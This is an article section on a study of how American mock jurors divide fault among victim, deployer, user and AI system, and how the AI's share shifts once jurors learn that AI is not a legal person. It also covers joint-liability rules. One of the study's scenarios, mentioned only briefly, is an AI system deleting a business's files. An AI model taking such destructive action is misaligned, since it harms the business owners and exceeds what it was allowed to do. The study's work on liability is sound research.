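
### How mock jurors move the blame

When an American case goes to trial, a jury may have to divide the fault. In a study published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide fault when they want to blame the AI itself, which the law doesn't allow. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories, none of which involved prompt injection. The stories were about scammers who faked a kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted business files.

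The participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Finally, participants learned how the law would convert their percentages into money, and they could revise the percentages while a calculator showed the results.

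Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the blame at least once. The AI received some blame in 97 of 389 judgements. In 71 of those, some of that blame later moved to someone other than the deployer: to the user alone in 31 cases, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17.

Three participants who first gave the same answer for the leaked manuscript show the difference this makes. Each had assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table applies their second answers to a $100,000 loss and deducts the victim's share.

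| Where the AI's 15% went | New shares: victim, deployer, user | Victim's award | Deployer pays its own share | Deployer's maximum under joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the deployer | 10, 55, 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| To everyone in proportion | 12, 47, 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| To the victim and user, along with some of the deployer's fault | 25, 30, 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

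If the user has no money and each defendant pays only its own share, the victim of the leak receives between $30,000 and $55,000. When jurors treat the deployer as the third participant did, the deployer also has less reason to prevent the next leak.

The figure of 71 in 97 includes people who scaled up everyone else's share, as the second participant did. Counting only increases beyond that scaling, blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgements, or 27%. Some of these shifts may still be people changing their minds by chance, because no comparison group answered the question twice with the AI still on the list.

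Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors would invent fault to make a company pay. Under joint liability, finding the deployer even 1% at fault can let the victim collect the whole award from it. Among participants who learned this rule, only two of 68 judgements changed from assigning the deployer no fault to assigning it some. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 7.5).

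A version of the rule that applies only to defendants with at least 51% of the fault had a larger estimated effect, 6.8 points, but that could also have been chance. Combining all four legal rules they tested, the researchers found a small shift of 3.9 points in the victim's favour. People who crossed a legal threshold and explained why cited the facts of the case and never mentioned the money.

Based on this evidence, Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI and helps cause a harm that a court can't apportion. Their results suggest that jurors would rarely abuse the rule, but the participants worked alone online, without hearing lawyers or deliberating with one another. Joint liability wouldn't help victims when jurors shift the AI's blame onto the victims themselves.

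The study gives less guidance on how the layers of a product should share a loss. It treats the company that trained the model and the one that deployed it as a single party, on the grounds that they can settle their shares by contract. This repeats the argument about fees and bargaining, which works only if both companies can pay and negotiate. The researchers acknowledge that joint liability could burden small firms. A retailer found 5% at fault for a customer's $100,000 loss might have to pay all of it, then try to recover $95,000 from suppliers with much larger legal teams.
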